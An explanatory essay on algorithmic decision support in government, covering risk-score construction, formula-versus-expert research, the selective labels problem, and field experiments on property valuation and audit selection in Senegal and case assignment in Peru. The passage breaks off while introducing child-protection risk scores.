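# Algorithmic decision support in public institutions: which failures it removes and which it introduces

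## What decision support is, and the failures it is meant to cure

Algorithmic decision support is software that scores, ranks, drafts or recommends while an official keeps the final decision. It ranges from a points table that a clerk could add up by hand to a large language model. Public bodies use it to help choose whom to audit, which families to visit, whom to release before trial and who gets scarce housing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult a statistical risk assessment before trial. Its supporters hope decision support will correct some old faults of human administration: self-serving officials, offices that keep doing what they have always done, and institutions that notice change too late.

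Suppose a city's housing inspectorate receives a hundred reports of dangerous buildings one morning and has enough inspectors to visit ten. A supervisor might read all the reports and choose ten by her own judgment, a freedom called discretion. With decision support, software estimates the chance that an inspector would find a serious hazard at each building, and the supervisor considers those estimates when she chooses. She can still send someone to the building ranked forty-third because she remembers its stairwell. A decision like this, against the software's recommendation, is called an override. If the ten highest-ranked buildings instead go straight onto the inspectors' schedules, without anyone choosing case by case, the software replaces the supervisor's decision rather than supporting it.

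Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, distinguish software that supplies one input to an official, software that sets a default which stands unless a human changes it, and software whose output is final, subject only to court review. These categories can blur in practice, because a supervisor with two minutes per report may treat a suggestion as a default even if no one planned it.

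### How a risk score is built

A risk score is a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of a stated outcome. To build one, an agency needs past cases, facts it recorded about each, and an outcome it later observed. The sociologist Ernest Burgess built a simple one for the Illinois parole board in 1928. He chose 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and gave one point for each favourable fact. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

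Newer models differ mainly in that their weights are estimated from data. If today's report concerns a building built before 1950 with two earlier complaints, the inspectorate could search its past inspections for buildings like it. If inspectors found a serious hazard in 80 of 200 such buildings, today's report gets a score of 0.40. When dozens of facts are recorded about each building, too few past cases match exactly, so analysts fit a model that also uses data from similar cases. The model estimates R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of outcome Y among cases with recorded facts x.

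The score becomes a decision rule once someone adds a threshold. If the agency can inspect only ten buildings a day, the threshold can simply be the tenth-highest score that day. Otherwise the agency has to weigh two kinds of mistake. If missing a dangerous building is nine times as bad as sending an inspector for nothing, a visit is worth making whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The agency has to judge that ratio itself, because it can't be derived from statistics, and agencies do not always explain their choice. Liu and colleagues note that it is unclear where the thresholds in one widely circulated American table for pretrial release came from.

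A high score also doesn't mean that acting will help. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, but someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether the dance causes rain. Many public decisions involve both questions. For example, the highest-scoring report may concern an owner who ignores every repair order, while a visit to the building ranked twentieth would get the wiring fixed. Liu and colleagues separate ranking on E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome if the agency does nothing, from ranking on E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected difference that acting makes. They find that the more common practice is to fit a model to all past records without accounting for what the agency had already done in those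 cases.

### Self-interest, inertia, slow adaptation and noise

Economists describe official self-interest as a principal-agent problem, in which someone who acts for others has their own interests and knows things the others do not. The supervisor works for the city's residents, but they cannot see which reports she set aside. She may skip a friend's building, or favour quick visits that improve her monthly figures because she wants a promotion. She may also just want to avoid trouble. Slough (2018) ran a national experiment on Colombia's two largest social welfare programmes and found that officials gave less information to poor citizens and internal migrants. Slough argues that this happens because citizens control officials mainly by complaining to politicians, so officials put more effort into the groups that complain loudest.

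Coglianese and Lai suggest that software may be a more faithful agent than a human official, because it optimises whatever objective its operators define. Their claim depends on those operators acting responsibly and answering to the public. A formula cannot favour a landlord out of friendship, but the person who enters the data or chooses the objective still can.

Inertia is an institution's tendency to keep its backlog, rules and habits after the reasons for them have gone. For example, an office may still demand a paper copy of a form it already holds electronically. Backlogs can be far more serious. Early in 2022 the US Internal Revenue Service estimated that it still had as many as 35 million tax returns from 2021 to process, and it planned to hire up to 10,000 more people to sift through the paper. Coglianese and Lai use this example in The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human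 Algorithms* to argue that automated systems could clear such backlogs. That seems plausible, but automation does less to change outdated habits, since an office can process an obsolete form in a second and still require it.

Slow adaptation means that an institution learns of a change in circumstances, or acts on it, too late. An inspectorate might keep most of its staff in the old port district for years after the worst housing has shifted to the suburbs. Coglianese and Lai point to the US federal response to the pandemic in early 2020, which followed years of discounting the risk, though they do not claim that AI would have prevented the failure. Decision support seems less certain to cure slow adaptation than the other failures, because a model fitted to past cases keeps reflecting the conditions of those cases until someone refits it. Recht observes that medical risk assessments may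 stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years. Liu and colleagues report that critics of American pretrial scores use the term "zombie predictions" for a related fault, in which estimates overstate risk because the underlying data predate a reform.

Research on human judgment also identifies noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, as distinct from bias, which skews decisions in one direction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats the two as separate faults in a lecture published on the Blog of the APA as *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023). Two supervisors who are equally fair on average may still choose quite different buildings from the same hundred reports. Coglianese and Lai cite American disability benefits, where results differ markedly from one official to another. A fixed formula removes noise almost by definition,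 because identical entries produce identical scores, though those scores may still be poor.

### What research on prediction has found since Meehl

Psychologists have compared formulas with experts for about a century. Prison psychiatrists also judged the men scored in Burgess's parole tally. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole, were markedly worse at predicting failure, and left a sizable share of cases undecided. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later counted the results again and found that the statistical method equalled or surpassed the experts in every comparison.

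The larger review that Grove and Meehl summarise covers 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation and bankruptcy. They counted a difference as decisive only if it was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that measure, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 showed rough equality and 8 favoured the human. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. In most of the studies the human judges had all the information that went into the formula and more, so the result is not due to experts having less information. The full version, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), reports that the formula's average advantage was about 10%, and that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included clinical interviews.

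Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) quotes Sunstein's figures for the median study, in which formulas were correct 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. A gain this modest matters mainly to an agency that decides many thousands of cases.

Recht argues that the result follows almost from the way researchers keep score. Group together all cases with the same recorded facts x. Let n_x be the number of cases in a group, N the total, q_x the share in which the outcome occurred, and S(p, y) the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. A forecaster who must treat identical files identically then has an average penalty of

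Σ_x (n_x / N) · [ q_x · S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) · S(p_x, 0) ].

Each group's term depends only on q_x and the chosen penalty, so the best prediction does too. With squared error, S = (p − y)², the best prediction is q_x, the group's own rate. For example, inspectors found hazards in the old buildings 40% of the time. Predicting 0.40 for every one of them gives an average penalty of 0.24, while predicting 0.70 because they all look bad gives 0.33.

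An expert can do better only with information that is missing from x. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will disregard the 90% figure. Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice such things, but replied that one can count how often their exceptions turn out to be right. Keeping that count is harder than it sounds, for reasons explained below.

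Recht also gives the conditions under which we should expect formulas to outperform human judgment: there must be a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, a future that resembles the past, and agreement to judge performance on averages. Many public decisions meet these conditions, but a decision about what a particular family needs may not.

### Targets, measurements and missing outcomes

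A proxy objective is the measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises in place of the goal people care about. The inspectorate cares about danger, but its records contain violations, which depend partly on what inspectors looked for and could prove. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists several such substitutions, including re-arrest for reoffending and the cost of medical care for medical need. American health systems used predicted cost to select patients for extra care, which produced racial disparities in who got it. Liu and colleagues think it is wrong to blame this on naivety, since hospitals collect data largely for billing and cost is what they have. Officials also pursue proxies, such as monthly targets, but a supervisor can notice that a target no longer makes sense and quietly depart from it, whereas a formula will go on maximising it.

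To tell whether a proxy is good, or whether officials or formulas do better, one needs ground truth, meaning an independent measurement of what the decision is about. For the inspectorate, this might be a structural survey of randomly chosen buildings by engineers who have seen neither the scores nor the supervisor's picks. Surveys cost money, so researchers often use whatever label is already in the data. Guerdan and colleagues object to calling such labels "ground truth", because a model can match the label closely while both differ from the real target.

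Existing records also show outcomes only for the cases that somebody chose, a gap that Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court, for example, learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem at a small-loans company. When an officer granted a loan that the software would have refused, repayment records showed which of them was right. No such records existed for loans that the officer refused and the software would have granted.

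Suppose the supervisor with the hundred reports visits ten buildings and finds four dangerous. An analyst later runs a formula over the same reports, and it also picks ten buildings. Six of them were on the supervisor's list, and three of those six were dangerous. Nobody visited the formula's other four picks, so it would have found between three and seven dangerous buildings, and could have done worse or better than the supervisor.

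The records don't show how many of the four unvisited cases are dangerous. If the analyst assumes they are like the six visited ones, half are dangerous, and the formula's total of five is higher than the supervisor's. But the supervisor may have passed over those four because she recognised a caller who reports his neighbour every month. In that case, perhaps none is dangerous, and the formula's total of three is lower than hers.

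Statisticians can narrow the range of possible answers without reducing it to one. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial of two human procedures helps because each reveals outcomes that the other leaves hidden. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of answers where officials act on unrecorded information. It obtains a single answer only by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, outcomes are missing at random. The supervisor's knowledge of the caller violates that assumption. Inspecting a few buildings at random would settle the question, if the agency could spare the inspectors.

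What the supervisor knew about the caller is soft information, which is what an official knows about a case or a colleague that no database records. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, developed the distinction between hard and soft information for banking, where a borrower's payment history is hard and a loan officer's sense of the borrower's honesty is soft. The officer can score honesty from one to five, but another officer may mean something different by a three, and the score leaves out the circumstances that gave the impression its meaning. The person who gathers soft information must often also make the decision. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) gives this kind of knowledge as a reason why real allocation systems let frontline staff override a default. But outsiders cannot verify it. An exception based on such knowledge may look the same on paper as a favour to a friend, so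 a rule that prevents favours may also prevent officials from using what they know.

### Compared with what?

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that an agency should compare software with the human procedure it would replace, task by task, and adopt the software if it does demonstrably better. They think an agency should not reject a system simply because it falls short on accuracy or fairness, since the human procedures government already uses are complex and opaque, and fail through fatigue, prejudice and groupthink. In *Assessing Automated Administration* they add four preconditions: enough money and expertise, a goal precise enough to write as mathematics, sufficient data, and data that still fit the population in question. They advise against automation where an agency cannot meet these even minimally.

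The standard seems right as far as it goes. It rules out rejecting a score for errors that officials make more often, and adopting one because of accuracy figures that aren't compared with those of officials. Applying it requires care in identifying the human procedure. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for whatever an agency would do without the model. Agencies often apply a set of priority categories and seldom rely on free expert judgment. American housing agencies, for instance, rank applicants for vouchers by a loose mixture of local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help.

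The main objection is that two procedures can have the same error rate and still differ in important ways. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that optimistic claims about AI rely on comparisons with flawed humans and overlook what is lost by replacing them, including attention to the moral side of a decision. A mistake in a national formula also affects everyone it covers, perhaps within a week, whereas a careless supervisor harms only the people in her own district. People may find it harder to contest a score than to argue with an official who can be required to give reasons. Control also moves from many local officials to whoever writes the specification, sometimes a private contractor. For such reasons, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, would treat decision systems built on predictions about individuals as illegitimate by default, until the developer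 shows how the system avoids the recurring flaws they identify.

Coglianese and Lai have a partial answer. A shared formula is easier to correct than the habits of a large workforce, and their checklist includes effects on the people concerned and on society as well as accuracy. Appeals are not a sure remedy either, because they can add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which parents, most of them wealthy, successfully appeal against their children's correctly low grades. Even so, error rates do not show who controls a system, and a comparison that leaves this out is incomplete.

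### The cases

In each of the eight cases that follow, a public body gave part of its officials' work to software or automatic equipment, or set out to. The selection favours randomised experiments and independent measurements because of the selective labels problem. It includes both failures and successes.

Experiments in Senegal and Peru test the value of soft information by comparing formulas directly with officials' judgment. Two trials in child protection examine what changes when caseworkers see a score but still make the decision, and the American evidence on pretrial release covers what judges do when they disagree with a score. Virus testing at the Greek border in 2020 tests adaptation, since the facts changed from week to week. Audit selection at the US tax agency concerns the choice of target. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that automatically issued welfare debts, concerns scale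 and the chance to contest a decision. The cases of procurement in Albania and pollution readings in China involve officials who stand to gain from the result. The last case, on inertia, is the use of language models to find and rewrite old regulations in the United States.

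## Experiments in Senegal and Peru that replaced officials' judgment with a formula

Three recent field experiments divided a workload between officials and a formula and compared the results. Each formula replaced one decision, and officials still did the work that followed. In Dakar, the capital of Senegal, a formula valued property much more accurately than officials did. But in Senegal's tax audits, inspectors chose better cases than a risk score did, and at Peru's environmental agency, managers distributed cases somewhat better than an optimisation program.

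### Property values in Dakar

Senegal taxes property on the rent it earns or could earn in a year. The tax administration rarely knows this amount because most leases are informal, families often inherit houses without paperwork, and Dakar has no systematic addresses. *Discretion versus Algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compares ways of valuing buildings, using the city's first digital property census, which the administration carried out mostly between 2021 and 2023. The paper estimates that only 15% of owners in the areas studied were registered for the tax and that 9% paid it.

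The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with more than 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In one group, officials estimated each property's rent by asking the occupants, and used their own judgment if nobody could tell them or the answer seemed unrealistic. In the other, officials recorded 18 features visible from the street, such as the state of the fence and the type of cladding, and software used these to calculate a value that the officials did not see. The 268 officials were temporary employees with four days' training. Most of them worked in both groups, so a difference in staff is unlikely to explain the results.

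The experiment had an unusually good source of ground truth. Licensed real estate assessors, who charge ten times an official's daily fee, valued 4,916 properties across the region. The researchers fitted their formula to these valuations:

ln V = α + β ln A + γF + Σ_k θ_k X_k + S + ε.

Here V is the annual rental value, A the built area summed over all floors, F the number of floors and S a separate constant for each neighbourhood. The X_k are the features officials recorded, and ε is the part of the value the formula misses. Because the equation uses logarithms, β describes a proportional effect. In a version the researchers fitted to a smaller sample, β was 0.52, so a building with twice the footprint and the same number of floors has a predicted value about 43% higher (2^0.52 ≈ 1.43). When they fitted the same equation to the officials' valuations, β was only 0.36, which means officials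 gave too little weight to size. They also gave too little weight to location.

A second formula dropped the X_k and used only location, built area and number of floors, so that nobody would have to visit the property. The researchers took the built area from satellite images, but the images available at the time did not show height, so they took the floor counts from the assessors.

They then compared all three methods with the assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties in the census neighbourhoods. Officials' valuations differed from this benchmark by an average of about 8.5 million CFA francs in either direction. The formula that used officials' inputs reduced this gap by 45%, to 4.7 million francs, and the formula without their inputs reduced it by 56%, to about 3.7 million.

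The formula with less information did better in the field because officials often recorded buildings' features wrongly. On the assessors' data it had done slightly worse, with an average error of 35% of a property's value against 31% for the fuller formula. With the assessors' entries for the same buildings, the fuller formula's average gap would have been 1.9 million francs smaller. The type of cladding caused the most trouble, probably because it has six categories that take some expertise to tell apart. An agency that replaces its officials' judgment with a formula can therefore still lose accuracy through the data it asks them to enter.

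Officials' valuations were also noisy. Knebelmann and colleagues estimate that 34% of the variation in the valuation gap depended on which official visited, compared with 9% under the formula that used officials' inputs. As a result, owners of similar properties faced very different bills. On average, tax rates differed from the median by 143% of that median under officials' judgment, 60% under the formula with officials' inputs and 46% under the one without them. When the researchers removed building height from the formula without officials' inputs, the figure rose to 77%, still far below the result under officials' judgment.

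The officials' errors favoured the rich. The table shows the median effective tax rate, which is the tax bill divided by the property's true annual rental value.

| Properties | Rate due by law | Officials' judgment | Formula with officials' inputs | Formula without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest fifth | 4.4% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Most expensive fifth | 8.6% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The owner of a villa that would rent for 10 million francs a year owes 860,000 francs at the legal rate of 8.6%. At an effective rate of 1.7%, the bill is 170,000 francs. Ignoring allowances, that is the right tax on a villa that rents for just under 2 million francs, so the official must have recorded the villa at about a fifth of its value. The median recorded value in this group is slightly higher, at 23% of the benchmark, partly because owner-occupiers pay only 3.6% on the first 1.5 million francs,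 so a somewhat higher recorded value can produce the same bill.

Bribery does not seem to explain why officials undervalued expensive properties. Knebelmann and colleagues showed 166 officials photographs of one cheap and one expensive property, named the neighbourhood, and asked what each would rent for. No owner was present and nobody stood to gain from a low answer, yet officials put the expensive property at 31% of its true value on average. If bribes had caused the low valuations in the census itself, officials who had met the owner of an expensive property should have recorded lower values than those who had not. Instead, they recorded a median of 31% of its value, compared with 20% among officials who had not met the owner. In a later survey, only 1% of owners reported being asked for a bribe.

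This seems to me-too small a role for corruption to explain the undervaluation, and ignorance fits the evidence better.

About half of the officials rented their homes, at rents that were on average in the bottom 5% of the market, so they had little experience of expensive property. They neither delivered tax bills nor collected money. Officials who handle payments can offer more in return for a bribe, so a formula might have a larger effect on corruption among them.

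Besides lacking knowledge, officials applied their own idea of fairness in place of the tax code, which is a mild principal-agent problem. They valued the same building about 31% lower when the researchers described the owner in a photograph as retired rather than employed. In a survey, 42% of officials disagreed that it was fair for a retired owner to pay the tax. Retired owners in Dakar did not have lower incomes or cheaper homes.

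Better staffing would have helped only to a limited extent. The fuller formula's advantage over officials remained statistically significant until the researchers excluded the worst 39% of officials. A fact sheet about property values did not improve officials' answers in the photograph test, and officials did not become more accurate as they valued more buildings.

Officials still had an advantage with the cheapest fifth of properties. They recorded a median of 83% of the true value, whereas both formulas overvalued these properties by nearly a quarter. The formulas' errors were still smaller on average, but a government may reasonably think it worse to overtax a poor household than to undertax it. Officials did relatively well with cheap properties when they had met the owner or when the property was rented, which suggests that they learned something useful from their visits. Knebelmann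 and colleagues therefore consider a mixed policy, in which officials value the cheapest fifth and the formula values everything else. The administration would first have to predict which properties are in the cheapest fifth, and the researchers estimate that it would miss 17% of them.

Owners did not seem to mind the formula much. About half preferred it for the whole region, and 44.5% preferred it for their own property. When owners were shown hypothetical tax bills, their stated willingness to pay depended on the size of the bill but not significantly on the valuation method. Actual payments were 15% higher in the neighbourhoods where the administration sent bills based on the formula without officials' inputs.

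### Choosing firms to audit in Senegal

Until 2018 Senegal's tax inspectors chose every audit themselves. They tended to avoid small firms and firms that a colleague had recently audited, but followed no fixed rule. Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) registered an experiment with the tax administration in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*. They described a trade-off between the value of inspectors' private information and the risk of discrimination.

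Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, explain how they built a risk score to compete with the inspectors. They merged firms' tax declarations with records from customs, government contracts and trading partners, and looked for two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy is a conflict between a firm's declaration and somebody else's records, such as declared sales that are too low for the goods it imported. An anomaly is a figure that looks odd beside those of similar firms, such as a very thin profit margin. The last version of the score used four discrepancies and six anomalies. In symbols, the score of firm i was roughly

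R_i = Σ_t a_t Σ_k w_k s_ikt,

where s_ikt is the number of points the firm received for warning sign k in year t, w_k is the weight of that sign, and a_t gives slightly more weight to recent years. The sum covered four years.

The equation resembles the one in Dakar, but the researchers set the weights w_k by judgment instead of estimating them from thousands of independent valuations. They gave discrepancies more weight than anomalies because an anomaly may only reflect a bad year. They had too few digitised audit results to rely on machine learning, and they wanted inspectors to understand why a firm had been selected. An early machine-learning model predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simple score.

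Inspectors submitted their choices first. The researchers then added a similar number of the highest-scoring firms in each tax centre, along with some randomly chosen firms for desk audits, which inspectors carry out from the office. A committee removed a few firms, mostly because they had recently been audited. About half of the final programme came from the inspectors and half from the score.

The two methods chose very different firms. EDI (2018), the research programme that supported the experiment, presented early figures for 779 desk audits. Only 33 firms were on both the formula's list and the inspectors' list. The average risk score was 95 among firms chosen only by the formula, 33 among those chosen only by inspectors and 25 among those drawn at random. Either the inspectors were choosing little better than chance, or they were looking for something the score did not measure.

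The results favour the second possibility. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the formula selected. The formula's audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

These figures are revised from 18 points and 89%, which appeared in an earlier listing of the same World Bank paper and in the version that Bachas and colleagues published through the Centre for Economic Policy Research. The revised figures also appear in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026). Reyes Retana and Smith reran the code for the World Bank and reproduced every table in the main text (*Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, 2026). Neither their report nor the revised abstract explains why the estimate changed.

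The estimate had changed before. In 2022 Bachas and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the amounts that the two kinds of audit recovered. In a later abstract, Brockmeyer still described the evasion detected as similar, and added that the formula's audits were faster and needed less manpower. The 2022 analysis used partial data, which the researchers planned to replace with more complete records they were digitising by hand. That may explain the change between the early and late versions, but not the fall from 89% to 47%. The size of the inspectors' advantage is therefore less certain than its direction. In all these versions, inspectors carried out fewer of the formula's audits, and the formula did not detect more evasion overall.

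It's harder to say how much of the result reflects better selection. Inspectors knew which cases they had not chosen, because their spreadsheets marked them as "New methods". The head of the tax administration urged them to work through all their cases in a set order, but the experiment did not change their pay or career incentives. An inspector who doubts a case may postpone it or give up early, and so find less. The experiment is therefore a realistic test of what happens when an agency introduces a score and leaves the audits to the inspectors whose choices the score replaced, but a weaker test of whether inspectors or the score can better identify firms that evade tax.

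The score may also have measured the wrong thing. In the 2022 data, the firms chosen by inspectors declared 53% more turnover on average than those chosen by the formula. The score was meant to detect irregularity, and low declared turnover counted as a warning sign, but the tax administration also cares about how much money an audit recovers. For example, a firm with a turnover of 1 billion francs that evades tax worth 2% of it owes 20 million, while a firm with a turnover of 200 million that evades 5% owes 10 million. A score can correctly rank the smaller firm as more irregular and still direct the inspector to the audit that would recover less. A later section describes a similar choice about what to target at the American tax agency.

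Missing data were probably another problem, since customs records, government contracts and similar sources covered only about 28% of taxpayers. In the preliminary results, the formula's audits were more likely than the inspectors' to uncover some evasion where such records existed, and less likely where they did not. Badly chosen weights are unlikely to have been the main fault because, according to the 2025 paper, even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

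The finding on corruption is plausible because the inspector still conducts the audit and negotiates with the taxpayer. If bribes are paid mostly at that stage, a new way of choosing firms would do little to prevent them.

### Assigning cases at Peru's environmental agency

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, penalises firms that break environmental rules. Its legal analysts draft the charges, then a report on the firm's responsibility, and finally a decision that sets any fine. The agency must drop a case if it does not finish within nine months of notifying the firm of the charges, or twelve with an extension. In 2023 it had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts to reduce it. Managers had always assigned cases to analysts, and OEFA wanted to find out whether a program could do this better. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) evaluated the attempt in *Automated Assignment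 and Bureaucrat Productivity*.

The program treated an analyst's workload as a knapsack problem, named after a hiker who must choose the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. For each analyst, it solved

maximise Σ_i v_i z_i

subject to Σ_i t_i z_i ≤ T and Σ_i z_i ≤ K, with each z_i equal to 0 or 1.

Here z_i is 1 if the analyst takes up case i and 0 if the case waits. The value v_i reflects the importance or urgency of the case, and t_i is the time it should take. T is the analyst's available time, and K is the largest number of cases allowed.

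Suppose an analyst has 20 days. Case A needs 12 days and has a value of 9, while cases B and C need 10 days each and have values of 7 and 6. If she starts with the most valuable case, she takes A and has no time for another, so her total is 9. The program would choose B and C, which take exactly 20 days and total 13. With 1,400 cases, a manager could easily miss combinations like this.

But the program solved only part of the manager's problem, because it did not account for differences in how long each analyst would need for a given case. Before the knapsack step, it shuffled the cases within each economic sector, separated those with early deadlines, and divided them as evenly as possible among the analysts. It repeated this with 100 different shuffles, and OEFA kept the one with the most expected completions by the end of 2023. The expected time t_i depended on a case's sector and complexity,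 but not on the analyst. A manager might instead consider t_ia, the time analyst a would need for case i.

The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The program first prepared a list of cases for every analyst. OEFA then erased the control group's lists and asked managers to distribute those cases as they saw fit. In the final sample, 39 analysts received 572 cases from managers and 56 analysts received 833 from the program. Some cases, chosen at random, also displayed suggested completion dates.

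Ferreira and Cermeño León had preregistered the prediction that the program would increase timely completion. Instead, it reduced the share of cases completed by the end of the year by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average of about 40% for all cases. The raw figures were 44.1% for managers' cases and 37.8% for the program's. The evidence is only suggestive. When the researchers reassigned the treatment labels at random 1,000 times, about 7% of the trials produced a difference at least this large. Without adjustment for the characteristics of cases and analysts, the estimate was 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

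The program's schedule was also far too optimistic. It scheduled every case to finish before the end of December, but most were still unfinished by then. OEFA had set the expected processing times itself, and choosing the most promising of 100 schedules helps little if all of them assume processing times that analysts cannot meet.

The suggested dates did seem to help. Cases with a suggested date were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish on time, although this estimate, too, was only weakly significant. The gain appeared mainly among cases that managers had assigned. Some of it may have come from delaying other work, since analysts may have moved files with dates ahead of files without them. The dates left managers and analysts free to decide, as do the risk scores in the child protection trials in the next section.

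Ferreira and Cermeño León found no detectable effect of either change on the size of fines, the rate of appeals or how much appeals changed the fines. This counts against the idea that managers' analysts finished more cases by doing careless work. But these outcomes exist only for cases that progressed far enough, which is a form of the selective labels problem, so the results can't rule out a difference in quality among unfinished cases. The analysis of fines also covers just 396 cases.

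Managers' main advantage seems to have been in matching people to cases. When managers assigned cases, an experienced analyst's case was about 15 points more likely to be complex than a less experienced colleague's. When the program assigned them, the difference was 3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The program's shortfall was less than 1 point for simple cases and almost 9 points larger for complex ones. A slightly different analysis gives a smaller and statistically insignificant gap between simple and complex cases, so the matching explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers found no sign that the program's more equal workloads made analysts more productive.

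Managers may also have made better choices than usual because the program handled more than half of the analysts, leaving each manager fewer people to think about. The experiment could therefore overstate how well managers would do with the full workload.

### Why the formula won only in Dakar

Knebelmann and colleagues point to two differences between their study and the audit experiment: they had ground truth to calibrate their formula against, and the tax inspectors were highly skilled. Ferreira and Cermeño León emphasise managers' soft information. Each explanation has some support, but none fits all three experiments equally well.

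The availability of ground truth broadly fits the pattern of results. The Dakar formula learned from assessors' valuations of a representative sample of properties, whereas the designers of the audit score had no independent measurement of evasion, and OEFA had no measure of how long a given analyst would take over a given case. However, a test in the Dakar study weakens this explanation. The researchers refitted their formulas to values that owners and tenants had given in surveys, which were a much poorer guide. The refitted formulas explained only 33% to 58% of the variation in values, compared with about 90% for the best original one, yet they still had a smaller median error than the officials. Good calibration increased the formula's advantage, but a mediocre formula would have been enough to beat officials who knew so little about expensive houses.

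This points to officials' skill, which differed quite clearly between Dakar and the audit experiment. Dakar's officials were temporary workers who valued unfamiliar buildings after four days of training, while Senegal's tax inspectors specialise by economic sector or area and work with firms' accounts for a living. Skill also mattered within the Dakar workforce, where officials with at least three years of higher education were 23 points more likely to be among the better valuers. Peru is harder to classify because its managers knew the work well, but more than 60% of their analysts were new, so the managers can't have had long to learn what many of them were good at.

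The most direct evidence for the value of soft information comes from Dakar, where talking with the owner or tenant seems to have improved officials' valuations of cheap properties, but not of expensive ones. Soft information is probably of little use without skill, since an official who cannot judge what he sees gains little from a visit. In the audit experiment, the inspectors' success with firms that few databases covered would be consistent with their knowing things that the data did not show. But nobody measured that knowledge, and the inspectors' lack of effort on the formula's cases could explain part of the result.

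The Peruvian evidence for soft information is weaker than it first appears. Managers may well have known who wrote clearly or stayed calm under a deadline, but the researchers observed only that they gave complex cases to analysts with more years of experience. Years of experience are hard information, available in OEFA's personnel records, that the program's designers left out. They would have struggled to include it for everyone, because 34 of the analysts had not yet been hired when OEFA ran the program. A later version could use it, and might then close much of the gap without managers' impressions.

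The three tasks also differed in how much depended on officials after the formula was applied. A property valuation is complete once the software produces it, but an audit selection has no effect until an inspector carries out the audit, and inspectors were reluctant to do so. This may explain some of the result in Senegal's audits, but it does not apply to Peru, where analysts started the program's cases about as promptly as those from managers.

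Dakar had both better ground truth and less skilled officials, so the experiments cannot show how much each contributed. An audit score calibrated on randomly chosen firms would help separate the two. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, are developing such methods with income tax returns from Pakistan, which selected audits at random for several years. A new trial in Senegal could also hide from inspectors which cases the score had chosen, so that they would have no reason to put less effort into those cases.

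## Two trials of risk scores in child protection

Several American child protection agencies show officials a risk score but leave the decision to them, unlike the formulas in Senegal and Peru, which each took one decision away from officials. Randomised trials in Colorado and Pennsylvania suggest that showing officials a score can make children safer, though the results differ on how. The evidence is timely because, according to Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), federal officials are encouraging more agencies to adopt such scores.

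American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect, and they can't visit every family. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports. Someone reads out the allegation, others look up the family's history, and the team must agree whether to send an investigator. About three-quarters of these discussions take less than 15 minutes. The county investigates around 30% of reports, and many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

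An unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family, while a missed case can leave a child in danger. In California, most children whom investigators confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier report that nobody investigated.

### How the score works

The Colorado tool estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child from home and place the child in foster care within two years. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at Auckland University of Technology, fitted it to about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child on one report. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of recorded facts into a probability:

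p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_0 + Σ_j β_j x_ij))).

Here x_ij is fact j about child i, such as the number of earlier reports on the household, and β_j is its weight. With several hundred facts available, a model can easily pick up coincidences in the old data. The developers therefore used a regularised version called LASSO, which chooses the weights that minimise

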